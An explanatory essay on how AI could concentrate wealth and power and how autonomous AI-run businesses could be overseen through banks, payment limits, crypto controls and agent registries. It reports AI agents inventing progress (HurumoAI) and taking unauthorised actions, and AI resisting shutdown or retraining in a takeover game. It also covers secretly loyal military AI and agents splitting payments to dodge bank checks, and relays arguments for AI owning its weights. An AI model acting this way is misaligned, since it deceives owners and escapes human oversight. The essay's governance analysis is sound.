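Compounding can turn a tiny fortune into a dominant one if its owners keep a lead in growth for long enough. Suppose a group starts with a share *s* of all wealth, and its wealth grows *g* faster each year than everyone else's, with continuous compounding. The number of years until it owns half is:

ln((1 − *s*) / *s*) / *g*

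If a group starts with 0.1% of all wealth and its wealth grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it owns half of all wealth after ln(999) / 0.10, or about 69 years. If its wealth grows 30 points faster, it takes about 23 years.

| Share of all wealth | Lead of 10 points | Lead of 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 47 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 69 years | 23 years |
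| 90% | 91 years | 30 years |

The group could consist of families, companies or AI systems, since the formula depends only on growth. Most of the increase in the group's share of wealth comes late. If its wealth grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it still has only 1% of the total after 23 years, and other people might not think the group worth stopping.

A 10-point lead for 69 years would be extraordinary, and several things could end it. If the group spent its extra income on yachts or political campaigns, its share would not grow. A 5% annual wealth tax on the group alone would halve its lead, so it would take 138 years instead of 69 to own half the economy. Competition would shrink the lead if other investors could buy into the same companies or use equally good AI. The group's returns would probably fall too, because a group with that much wealth could not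 put all its money into a few small, fast-growing firms.

Confiscation might only delay the concentration of wealth. If the group owned half of everything and a government took nine tenths of that and gave it to everyone else, the group's share would fall to 5%. With the same lead of 10 points, its share would return to half after 29 years. With a lead of 30 points, this would take ten years. To limit the group's share permanently, a government would have to reduce the lead.

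### Could a few owners dominate politics?

Money has had surprisingly little influence on US elections so far. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes ways people could use AI wealth to gain political power without having to win over voters.

Governments could come to depend on a few AI companies for most of their revenue. If most people had no work and paid little tax, a government would lose more by offending the companies than by neglecting its voters. Elections might continue, but AI could change the economy so quickly between them that voters would have little influence.

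Owners would also need fewer people to cooperate with them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Workers can refuse, strike or talk to journalists, so anyone who needs that many has to persuade them that the work is acceptable. The owner of an AI workforce might not have to persuade anyone. In the most extreme cases Hadshar considers, a small group takes over a government using military AI systems that are secretly loyal to the group.

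A company or country might also become richer than the rest of the world combined. No company today earns as much as 1% of world income. By the formula above, one that reached 1% and then grew 30 percentage points a year faster than everyone else would earn half of world income after about 15 years. It would have to keep a near-monopoly on the best AI the whole time, and Hadshar notes many complications that make this less likely. Rivals might catch up, and competition might give most people access to very capable models. Powerful people who would lose out also have strong reasons to resist.

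Trammell and Patel are more optimistic that ordinary people could keep some power. They argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI may give many people the ability to destroy. A critic replied under their essay that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a government that runs on machines. Such a government might also see a large, free population as a danger. The critic's argument seems stronger, since a government facing constant threats of mass murder would probably increase surveillance before it shared any wealth.

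### Taxing the owners

Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the very rich. They think redistribution should become easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage hard work, but that incentive matters less if machines do the work. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, because people seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about what they can spend themselves. They also suggest a minimum spending rule to stop the fortunes of the most determined savers from outgrowing everyone else's.

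The tax would have to be global because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. She can't easily move a factory, but she can build all her new ones in the other country. At a return of 5% a year, she would have twice as much capital there after around a decade, but at a return of 100% it would take a year. Robot factories could also operate where there are few skilled workers, so more countries could compete for them. A country that stayed out of the agreement might attract so much capital that the others could no longer put pressure on it.

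Albrecht objects that taxing capital would hurt workers even if every country took part. Suppose savers insist on a return of 4% after tax. If governments take half of all capital income, an investment must earn 8% before tax, so nobody builds the factories that would have earned 6%. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

This objection is strongest during the transition, while most people still live on wages. If labour eventually earned almost nothing, there would be few wages left to reduce. Even before then, workers could gain overall if the government paid them more from the tax revenue than they lost in wages, though slower growth would leave less to share.

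A tax on consumption would do less to discourage saving. According to thezvi, the economist Tom Holden prefers it because he thinks inequality matters mainly in what people consume. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would be efficient in a simple model of an automated economy. But ownership would still become more concentrated, which matters if ownership brings power.

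Governments could also tax land and other natural resources, which nobody can move abroad. Trammell and Patel estimate that these provide at most about 5% of world income. If income per person were $80,000, a tax that took the whole 5% would pay everyone $4,000 a year. If AI raised average income tenfold and the proportion stayed the same, it would pay $40,000. A fairly small tax could therefore keep people comfortable in a very rich economy, as thezvi also argues, but it would do little to narrow the gap between them and the owners.

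### Public funds, wider shareholding and cheap goods

A public fund can share profits without taxing them, by owning part of the companies that earn them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. If 70% of national income went to owners of capital and a national fund owned a fifth of all capital, the fund would receive 14% of national income. The government would need to buy or be given the shares before their price reflected the expected profits, and later governments would have to resist spending the fund. In the most extreme version, the state would own all capital. Trammell and Patel note that this would not require central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could still compete using the state's money.

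When more people own shares, they hold the assets directly and depend less on a government's goodwill. A 2025 US tax law created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for those born from 2025 to 2028. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public and for banks to invest small savers' deposits in those firms. They also mention a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few listed companies, which governments would regulate like utilities.

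Shares help only people who own and keep them, and in 2022, 42% of Americans owned none. If wages disappeared, a family that sold its shares to pay for an emergency might never earn enough to buy them back. Trammell and Patel therefore consider limiting how quickly people may spend their assets, although many families would resent a rule that stopped them from using their own savings in a crisis.

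AI could also make everyone better off by making goods cheaper, with no new tax or fund. This requires enough competition for companies to pass on their lower costs, and AI agents that set prices might prevent that competition. People would also need some income to buy even very cheap food.

Rising prices for scarce goods could also cancel out what people save on cheaper services. Suppose a family spends $10,000 a year on services and $30,000 on housing, food and energy. If AI made the services 90% cheaper, the family would save $9,000. But if AI companies' demand for land and electricity raised the price of housing, food and energy by 30%, the family would pay $9,000 more for them and be no better off.

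### When institutions no longer need people

All these measures depend on governments wanting to help their citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they rely on them, and that AI could end this reliance without anyone planning it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions depend on them for work, taxes and military service. They compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. Because such a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes, it has less reason to give them a say. It can also buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

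The process would start with ordinary decisions. Human review makes a company slower than its rivals, so companies would let AI systems choose suppliers and investments. Workers would lose wages and buy less. Consumer spending is now about 70% of the US economy, but as it shrank, companies would find it more profitable to serve other AI-run companies. Those companies would spend some of their profits lobbying against rules that slow them down. Governments would automate their offices and armies to keep up with other countries. At each stage, the people in charge may be doing what seems sensible, and each AI system may be following its instructions.

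Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people live well but decide less and less about what the economy produces. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Welfare payments could prevent poverty, but they would also make people depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

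*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. People may lose their wages to machines, but the machines still have human owners. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those owners. If they do earn wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Companies also have no obvious competitive reason to give AI systems property. An owner can keep up with rivals by letting her agents make money unsupervised, and still keep what they earn.

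On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality among people, not the disempowerment of everyone. According to the notes, it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were honest and loyal. Only a few dozen people would need to agree to slow down, and their own AI advisers would warn them of the danger. The notes include a guess that, if researchers learn to make AI do what people want, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by badly aligned AI.

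The reply is convincing about who would legally own the wealth but weaker about who would control it, because it depends on agents telling their owners the truth. The agents at HurumoAI, the journalist Evan Ratliff's experimental company, invented progress on work that nobody had done. If Nora's agent told her every year that the profits had to go into new computers, and she could not check, she would own a growing company without receiving or directing any of its money. Owners might also choose to be misled. The notes describe a future in which most people prefer AI that flatters them and a shrinking minority want the truth.

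Both sides assume that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as one of their shared assumptions. If progress stalled while companies and armies still needed many people, workers and voters would keep some of their bargaining power.

### Should AI systems own property?

Some writers want the law to let AI systems hold wealth because they think this would make conflict with people less likely. The most detailed argument is in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They expect future AI systems that match human abilities to have goals that partly conflict with people's. The company that owned such a system would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist because either would stop it from achieving its goals. Each side would then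 have a reason to attack first.

Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first and the AI systems' second.

| | AI systems stay peaceful | AI systems attack |
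|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI systems stay peaceful, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If the AI systems attack, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. The AI systems face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. People could then trade computing power for, say, a cure for a cancer, and both sides would gain. If many years of such trade added 10 to each side's payoff from peace, each would get 13 if both stayed peaceful and only 5 by attacking a peaceful opponent. With these numbers, attacking is still the best response to an attack, so trade makes peace stable only if each side also trusts the other to keep it.

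Salib and Goldstein reject several simpler solutions. They argue that threatening to punish AI systems would achieve little if the systems already expected people to switch them off. A right not to be switched off would benefit AI systems only at people's expense, so people would be tempted to withdraw it later. A peace treaty would not help either, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Small contracts are easier to enforce, and each one gives both sides more to lose from conflict. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose would not prevent every conflict, and they think AI systems would need legal duties as well.

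*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving an AI system permanent ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and of the computing power it needs. A system whose existence was secure would have less to gain from a violent takeover. It would also have a reason to keep supporting the arrangement, because the law securing its ownership would also protect it from other AI systems.

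Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, argues that it would be unjust to deny advanced AI systems freedom on the grounds that they are not biological. He thinks they will probably have complex preferences and may well be conscious. He compares this to parents designing a child to serve them and forcibly rewriting the child's wishes whenever they differed from their own, which would horrify most people. Barnett accepts that governments should extend freedoms to AI gradually. He also distinguishes a violent loss of human power from a peaceful one, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks while their lives improve.

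The main reply to Salib and Goldstein is that property rights for AI might prevent a war by giving AI systems most of what they could have won by fighting. thezvi argues that AI systems would be the best investors, so if they could own capital, they would end up with all of it, even if everyone respected human property. They might then agree among themselves to take what people had left, as other groups have done to rich but powerless minorities. The compounding example shows how this could begin with a very small share.

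Peace through trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still earn money after AI became better at every task, because AI systems would earn more by specialising in what they did best and leaving the rest to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a robot can do an hour of Nora's work in one minute, and that minute costs 5 cents, nobody would pay Nora more than 5 cents an hour. People could still sell or rent out land and other assets, but someone with only their labour to offer would have almost nothing to trade.

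Barnett's argument depends on whether AI systems have consciousness or interests of their own, which nobody can yet establish. If they have neither, people would have given up wealth and influence for nothing, and might not be able to get them back. It is also unclear how free AI systems would become rich if competition between copies kept their pay low. Barnett replies that AI systems might earn more while they were still scarce, or if regulation limited the number that developers could create.

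### What happened to the French nobility?

Even if the law reserves property for people, they may not be able to keep it. In an online debate about investing before advanced AI arrives, a sceptic asked how much of its capital the French nobility had left at the end of the Revolution, implying that a legal title is worth little once its holder cannot defend it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared human property rights in a world of superhuman AI to an index card waved at the sea.

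The French Revolution is a mixed example. The new government confiscated the land of nobles who fled and abolished the payments peasants owed their lords, but many nobles who stayed kept their estates. As a group, the nobles lost power much faster than they lost their land. Barnett uses a gentler comparison, the landowners of the Industrial Revolution, who lost their dominance to manufacturers, though many became richer by investing in the new industries.

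Those landowners could understand a railway company's accounts and sue it in a court run by people. In the online debate, the reply to the question about the French nobility was that owners might lose their capital legally, without a revolution. It would be as if a few nobles had made the kingdom's laws so complicated that the others lost their estates without seeing how. If Nora owned 1% of a robot company, its controlling shareholders could sell its best patents cheaply to another company they own, or pay themselves large salaries instead of paying dividends. Minority shareholders can sue over such schemes today, but only if they notice them.

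A violent revolution, by people or by AI, would put the largest fortunes at risk, whereas complicated transactions would hurt small investors first, because rich owners could afford better AI advisers to check them. The small investors' wealth would then pass to other people, not to AI systems. AI systems would gain control this way only if even the richest owners had no adviser they could trust, or if no court or police force could act on a trusted adviser's warnings.

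Owners therefore need to be able to find out what their assets earn, understand attempts to take those assets, and get somebody to enforce their rights. Owning more shares does not directly provide these abilities, though it helps to pay for them.

### The facts that would decide the outcome

Whether existing owners gain depends first on how completely machines can replace people. If companies still need workers for important tasks, wages could rise along with profits. The capital share (the share of income that goes to owners of capital) over several years would be better evidence than the number of jobs AI takes over, because people who lose one job may find another.

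How widely the gains are spread depends on who owns the fastest-growing companies and whether governments can tax them. Useful evidence would include how many households own shares in AI companies, how much of those companies' growth happens before the public can invest, and whether countries that raise taxes on capital lose investment to others. Governments that wait to act until AI companies provide most tax revenue may find those companies much harder to tax.

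AI systems could legally own the wealth only if some government let them own property, but they could control it in practice if owners just stopped directing their agents. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions they make. A large amount of unsupervised spending would not prove that owners had lost control, because they might be satisfied with the results. A more direct test is whether owners who ask for their money back receive it.

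## Who could oversee an autonomous business, and how?

Outsiders can still restrain a business that AI agents run, mainly by controlling its access to money and computing power. In an ordinary company, employees can also refuse orders or report them, and that check is harder to replace. Banks are probably the best substitute today because they already monitor payments and can block them. But they have much less control over cryptocurrency, and relying on them would give them more power over everybody else.

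### The people who restrain an ordinary company

Suppose Nora learns that a lamp model her company sells has faulty wiring, and she decides to keep selling it. If the company has twelve employees, one might refuse to reorder the lamp, and another who has read the complaints might call a safety regulator. If AI agents do these jobs, they may do as they are told. If an agent decides to keep selling the lamp without Nora's knowledge, she has no employee to warn her.

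The table lists who restrains an ordinary company and what might replace them.

| Who restrains the company | What is lost if nobody works there | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | People with a legal duty to question managers | An outside person who can pause the agent |
| Staff | People who see wrongdoing and can refuse or report it | A second agent, from another developer, that can block actions and alert a regulator |
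| Auditors | Employees to interview, and records that different people kept | Figures directly from banks and suppliers, and tests on a copy of the agent |
| Lenders | A manager whose honesty and experience they can judge | Loan terms that give the lender constant access to the accounts |
| Banks | Somebody in the business to call about a strange payment | A named person who must answer for the agent |
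| Tax offices | Payroll records that they can compare with employees' tax returns | Sales records from payment companies |
| Courts | Managers to question, or to jail for disobeying an order | Orders to the owner, the bank and the company that hosts the agent |

Some replacements for existing restraints might work better than the originals. An auditor could put a copy of an AI agent through a thousand simulated crises to see when it would falsify the accounts, which is impossible with a human manager. Other restraints may disappear whether or not people work at the company. For example, a company that pays for everything from its own profits doesn't have to satisfy a lender.

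Staff are especially hard to replace because they differ from one another. Suppose each of Nora's twelve employees has a 10% chance of reporting the faulty lamp, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If twelve copies of one AI model do the work, they will probably all make the same choice, so the chance may stay close to 10%. Real employees also influence each other, and many keep quiet to protect their jobs, so 72% is probably too high. But adding more copies of the same agent would do little to raise the chance of a report.

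### Why punishments lose their target

The law professor Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats using an AI agent as a problem of delegation. A principal, the person who delegates, usually knows less about the work than the agent does, has to leave some decisions to the agent and can't be sure the agent is loyal. Principals deal with these problems by rewarding human agents, monitoring them and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that all three methods may fail with AI agents.

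A company director who breaks the law may go to prison, lose the right to run companies or struggle to find work again. AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, and they may not care about their reputation. If a court disqualified Nora's agent from managing companies, she could start an identical copy under another name.

Developers could try to make agents care about penalties, but Kolt warns that this might backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist a shutdown. Penalties also do not fix incompetence, such as when an agent gives customers wrong information because it has never encountered their situation.

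Fines can still affect an agent that tries to maximise profit, but only as another cost. Suppose the agent's company would gain $5,000 by breaking a safety rule and has a 10% chance of getting caught. A $40,000 fine has an expected cost of $4,000, so the agent would break the rule. The fine would have to exceed $50,000 to deter it. If the company had only $30,000, it couldn't pay a fine that large, so no fine would deter the agent. A human manager might obey the rule anyway for fear of prison.

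Punishing the people behind the agent avoids this problem if the law holds them responsible. Kolt discusses a warning that ordinary agency law could instead let people escape liability by making their agents more autonomous, because they are less likely to be liable for an agent they do not control.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not accept that excuse from the financial firms it regulates. Its guidance, published in November 2026, holds firms and their senior managers responsible even when another company supplies the AI, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that the FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute. This works because a regulated firm must have senior managers. The same approach would fail at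 a lamp company with no human manager or owner, because a court would have no one to punish.

Closer monitoring has limits too. People cannot check every decision an agent makes at high speed, and trying to would remove much of the reason for using one. Kolt considers AI monitors promising but notes that they could fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Monitors only detect problems, so somebody still needs the power to stop them from continuing.

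### Payments as a point of control

In laboratory tests in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions, which is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone. Another approach is to limit what an agent can do, whatever it tries to do. Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that payment systems are well suited to this. The essay appeared on the bank's staff blog, which does not represent the bank's official views.

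Denton starts from how much more an agent can do with access to money. It can hire people for tasks it can't do, rent computers to run more copies of itself or buy advertising. Payments are also easy to measure, and most pass through a small number of banks, card networks and payment companies, which can see transactions and refuse them. Laws against money laundering and sanctions breaches already require these companies to do both.

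Governments could therefore adapt an existing system instead of building a new one. Denton suggests registering the wallets that agents control, limiting how much agents can spend and on what, and sending unusual payments to a person for review. Authorities could also prepare powers to cut off agents in dangerous situations. He calls this approach "reversible" because a government can relax the limits if the fears behind them prove exaggerated.

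An overseer can block an agent's payments without understanding how the agent works. Kolt points out that an agent may create further agents to help it, and shutting down one could leave the others active. If they all spend from the same bank account, freezing that account stops them all from spending, however many there are.

However, payment monitoring can miss unauthorised purchases that look normal. Denton mentions a *Washington Post* journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm the order. To a bank, this would look like somebody buying groceries. Denton also claims that AI systems cannot act at a meaningful scale without financial access, which seems too strong. An agent whose owner has paid a year's server rent in advance could still send millions of fraudulent emails after a bank froze its account.

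### Following one suspicious payment

Suppose Nora's company has an account at a London bank. One night, the company's agent tries to send £40,000 to a foreign computing company that it has never paid before. Under British law, the bank might respond as follows.

1. The bank has already checked who is behind the account. When the company applied, the bank had to look for anyone who owned or controlled more than a quarter of it, and found Nora. If it had found no such person, it could have recorded the senior manager instead.
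2. The bank's software compares the payment with the company's past payments. The recipient is new and the amount is unusually large, so the software holds the payment for an employee to review.
3. If the employee suspects a mistake or a theft from the company, she calls Nora, who can cancel the payment. If she suspects that the company is laundering money, she must be careful not to alert Nora, because doing so could be a crime.
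4. The bank reports its suspicion to the National Crime Agency and asks for consent to make the payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it does, the bank must wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that period.
5. The police can ask a magistrates' court to freeze the account for up to two years. The company can ask the court to lift the freeze.

The process depends heavily on the first step. If a company has no human owner or manager, the bank has nobody to record and should refuse to open an account. This may restrict companies without owners more effectively than company law does, since a court might not examine such a company until it had caused harm. But the check relies on accurate information, and Nora could pay someone to pose as the owner, as criminals already do with shell companies.

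An agent could also avoid the second step by splitting the £40,000 into two hundred payments of £200 to different accounts, each of which might look normal. A daily limit on payments to new recipients would catch this, whether the agent was trying to evade the bank or just buying from many small suppliers.

There seems to be no public record of a court or bank freezing a company's funds because an AI agent had taken control of them. The closest examples are the steps JPMorgan Chase and other American banks have taken against agents that did more than customers asked. Banks may also refuse agents from the start. In its November guidance, the FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a wallet it controls.

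### What can anyone do without a bank?

If the agent held bitcoin in a self-custody wallet, it could send the money without any of these checks. No bank would have asked who owned the wallet, and none could hold the payment or freeze the balance. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes this as a new source of harm from AI. A government could block a transfer only by controlling most of the computers that run the network, which is very difficult. Once the transfer has gone through, normally nobody can reverse it.

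The public record of transactions would show the wallet's address and the amount, but not the owner's name or whether a human or an AI was spending the money. Harm could also continue after an agent is shut down. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract would remain after the shutdown and could keep taking money from new victims.

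Several companies could still intervene. An exchange that converts bitcoin into ordinary money can identify its customers and refuse suspicious ones. A company that holds customers' keys can block transfers, as a bank can. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but the issuers of major stablecoins, such as the dollar token USDC, can freeze tokens in any wallet. Circle, which issues USDC, could freeze nearly all the money that agents spend through the x402 protocol, because almost all of those payments are in USDC.

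Each of these controls has gaps. An agent could choose an exchange in a country with weak rules, or use a "mixer", which combines many people's funds to hide where they came from. It could also swap its USDC for bitcoin before Circle acted. CoinGeek quotes the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, as saying that stablecoin issuers may struggle to control tokens that move between blockchains.

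Human criminals already exploit these gaps. FATF's *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) cites an estimate that stablecoins made up 84% of the value of illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2025, often through self-custody wallets. This does not mean that 84% of stablecoin payments were illegal, but it does show that issuers' power to freeze tokens has not kept criminals away.

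The company that hosts the agent could also switch it off. But Marino and Juels note that the company may not know its customer is an AI agent, especially if it sells computing power automatically through a smart contract. Some developers want to run agents on networks of protected machines so that no single operator can shut the agents down.

For now, an agent with only cryptocurrency would struggle to run most businesses. Denton points out that companies still buy most of their supplies and labour through the regulated financial system, so the agent would eventually need to convert its money. This argument will weaken if more landlords, suppliers and workers accept stablecoins directly. Marino and Juels therefore recommend spending limits, a required second signature and human approval of unusual payments. Many of these safeguards must be in place before the agent gets the money.

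### Identity, registration and records

A bank can't apply special rules to agents unless it can tell when it is dealing with one. Kolt describes a proposal for identifiers that show when an agent is involved, continuous tracking of what agents do, and logs that investigators can examine later.

A wholesaler might use an identifier for Nora's agent to see that the lamp company is responsible for it, that it can spend $10,000 and that nobody has withdrawn its authority. The wholesaler could then check a public register to see whether those details were still true. If the agent later placed a dangerous order, a log would help an investigator learn whether Nora had requested it, an attacker had tricked the agent or the agent had made a mistake.

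An agent might invent achievements, as HurumoAI's agents did, so the log should combine the agent's own records with those from the systems that carry out its actions, such as the bank and the wholesaler's order system. Developers can also read the reasoning an agent writes down as it works, but Kolt warns that this reasoning may not match how the agent reached its decision.

Gayan Benedict, a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, calls for stronger rules for autonomous organisations that hold assets or trade in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (2025). He argues that regulators now assume they can identify the people responsible, make them obey and act within a known jurisdiction. A business with anonymous owners, no manager and servers in several countries could make all three assumptions false. He proposes records that anyone can audit and a "kill switch"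 that regulators could use if a business threatened to destabilise a market.

Fully public records would have a serious disadvantage, however, because a log of every sale could help pricing agents keep prices high. These agents tend to charge more when they have good data about their rivals. Giving regulators the details and publishing only totals would avoid most of this problem.

Governments have begun to develop such rules but have not finished them. Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. It calls for records detailed enough to let people review an agent's decisions, and for human oversight where the risks are high (Albu, *Singapore's agentic AI governance framework*, 2026). In Britain, a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recommended a trusted framework for agents in finance, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the infrastructure for it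 does not fully exist. The FCA plans to work on such a framework with AI developers and other regulators. It will cover agents' identity, their permissions and who is accountable for the agents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA also expects firms to report serious AI failures and near misses.

British finance may still have time to set these rules before agents act alone on a large scale. Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed a full Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey does not represent the whole industry, and it provides no evidence about shops or software companies.

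Registration would work best for businesses that want to follow the law. A criminal could leave an agent unregistered and have it log in as a human customer. Registration would constrain criminals only if banks and computing companies refused to serve unregistered agents and were good at detecting them. Regulators would also need to cooperate across borders, since a business could otherwise register wherever the rules were weakest.

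### How much checking is worth the cost?

If a person has to confirm every action, an agent loses much of its advantage, as Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points out. But a wrong payment can cost far more than a short delay. Suppose a check always detects a wrong payment, which would otherwise lose the whole amount. The check is worth making if the payment is larger than:

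cost of the check / chance that the payment is wrong

A two-minute check by a $30-an-hour employee costs $1. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, Nora should check payments above $1,000. If the delay also costs her $4 on average, perhaps because a supplier sells out, she should check only those above $5,000. If an agent starts getting one payment in 100 wrong, the threshold falls to $500.

The calculation supports letting agents make small payments immediately and having people review large ones. But it leaves out harm to others. The wrong electrical part, bought for $300, could cause a fire that costs $4 million, so the size of a payment is a poor guide to some risks. Nora might also ignore losses that would fall on her customers, which is a reason for a regulator to set some of the limits.

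Registration and records add fixed costs, which are harder on small firms. In the lamp market described earlier, where 19 companies each had fixed costs of $25,000 a year, an extra $10,000 for compliance would reduce the number of companies to about 16 and raise the price of a lamp from $25 to about $26. Customers might gladly pay another dollar for safer lamps, but a global retailer can afford $10,000 much more easily than Nora can. Payment companies could reduce the burden by producing most of the records automatically.

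### Would oversight just move power to the overseers?

Critics could object that these measures would take power from AI agents and their owners and give it to banks, technology platforms and governments. They would be partly right, because Denton's argument depends on a few institutions' ability to observe and block most payments, and they could misuse that power.

In a real example that did not involve AI, the Canadian government used emergency powers in February 2022 against protesters who had blocked streets and border crossings with trucks, and banks froze more than 200 accounts without court orders. A Federal Court judge ruled in 2024 that using those powers had been unreasonable. The accounts were open again by then, so the freeze was reversible in a narrow sense, but the protesters had been without their money when they needed it.

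Denton wants to protect people's control over their own finances by applying the extra limits only to agents. That distinction will be hard to maintain if most people use agents to pay their bills. A rule that let a bank block any agent at will would then let it block almost any customer.

Monitoring mistakes could also affect many honest businesses. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 autonomous businesses are dangerous, and a monitoring system flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 999 businesses. About 8% of the flagged businesses are dangerous, so freezing every flagged account would mostly hurt innocent owners. Holding one payment for a person to review would do much less damage.

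The objection does not show that businesses would be better off without oversight. Banks and governments already have these powers over companies with human managers, and exempting autonomous firms would give every company a reason to replace its managers with AI. An overseer that can only block payments also has less power than one that can make them. A bank that freezes Nora's account can harm her company, but it cannot use her $50,000 to buy a rival or fund a political campaign.

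The danger is greater when the overseer competes with the businesses it oversees. Some online platforms already restrict AI agents, according to Solicitors Journal. A marketplace might block outside agents for safety reasons, or because it wants shoppers to use its own. A regulator could require the marketplace to publish its security standards and admit any agent that meets them. Banks may also face some pressure to accept agents. The law firm Freshfields (2026) asks whether British rules on treating customers well could require banks to accommodate customers who want agents to make payments for them.

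Dividing oversight among several bodies would make abuse harder. Denton suggests that a central bank could handle threats to financial stability while consumer regulators kept the register of agents, though he also mentions a single new authority as an alternative. That authority could act faster, but anyone who captured it could shut down any autonomous business in the country. If powers were divided, a bank could hold a payment, but only a court could keep an account frozen.

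Time limits matter as much as the right to appeal. If Nora's company has enough cash elsewhere to pay its suppliers for 20 days, it can survive a mistaken five-day freeze but might not survive a 38-day one, even if a judge later agreed that the bank had been wrong. An emergency freeze could end automatically after a few days unless the authorities persuaded a judge to extend it. The company could also receive compensation if the authorities had acted carelessly.
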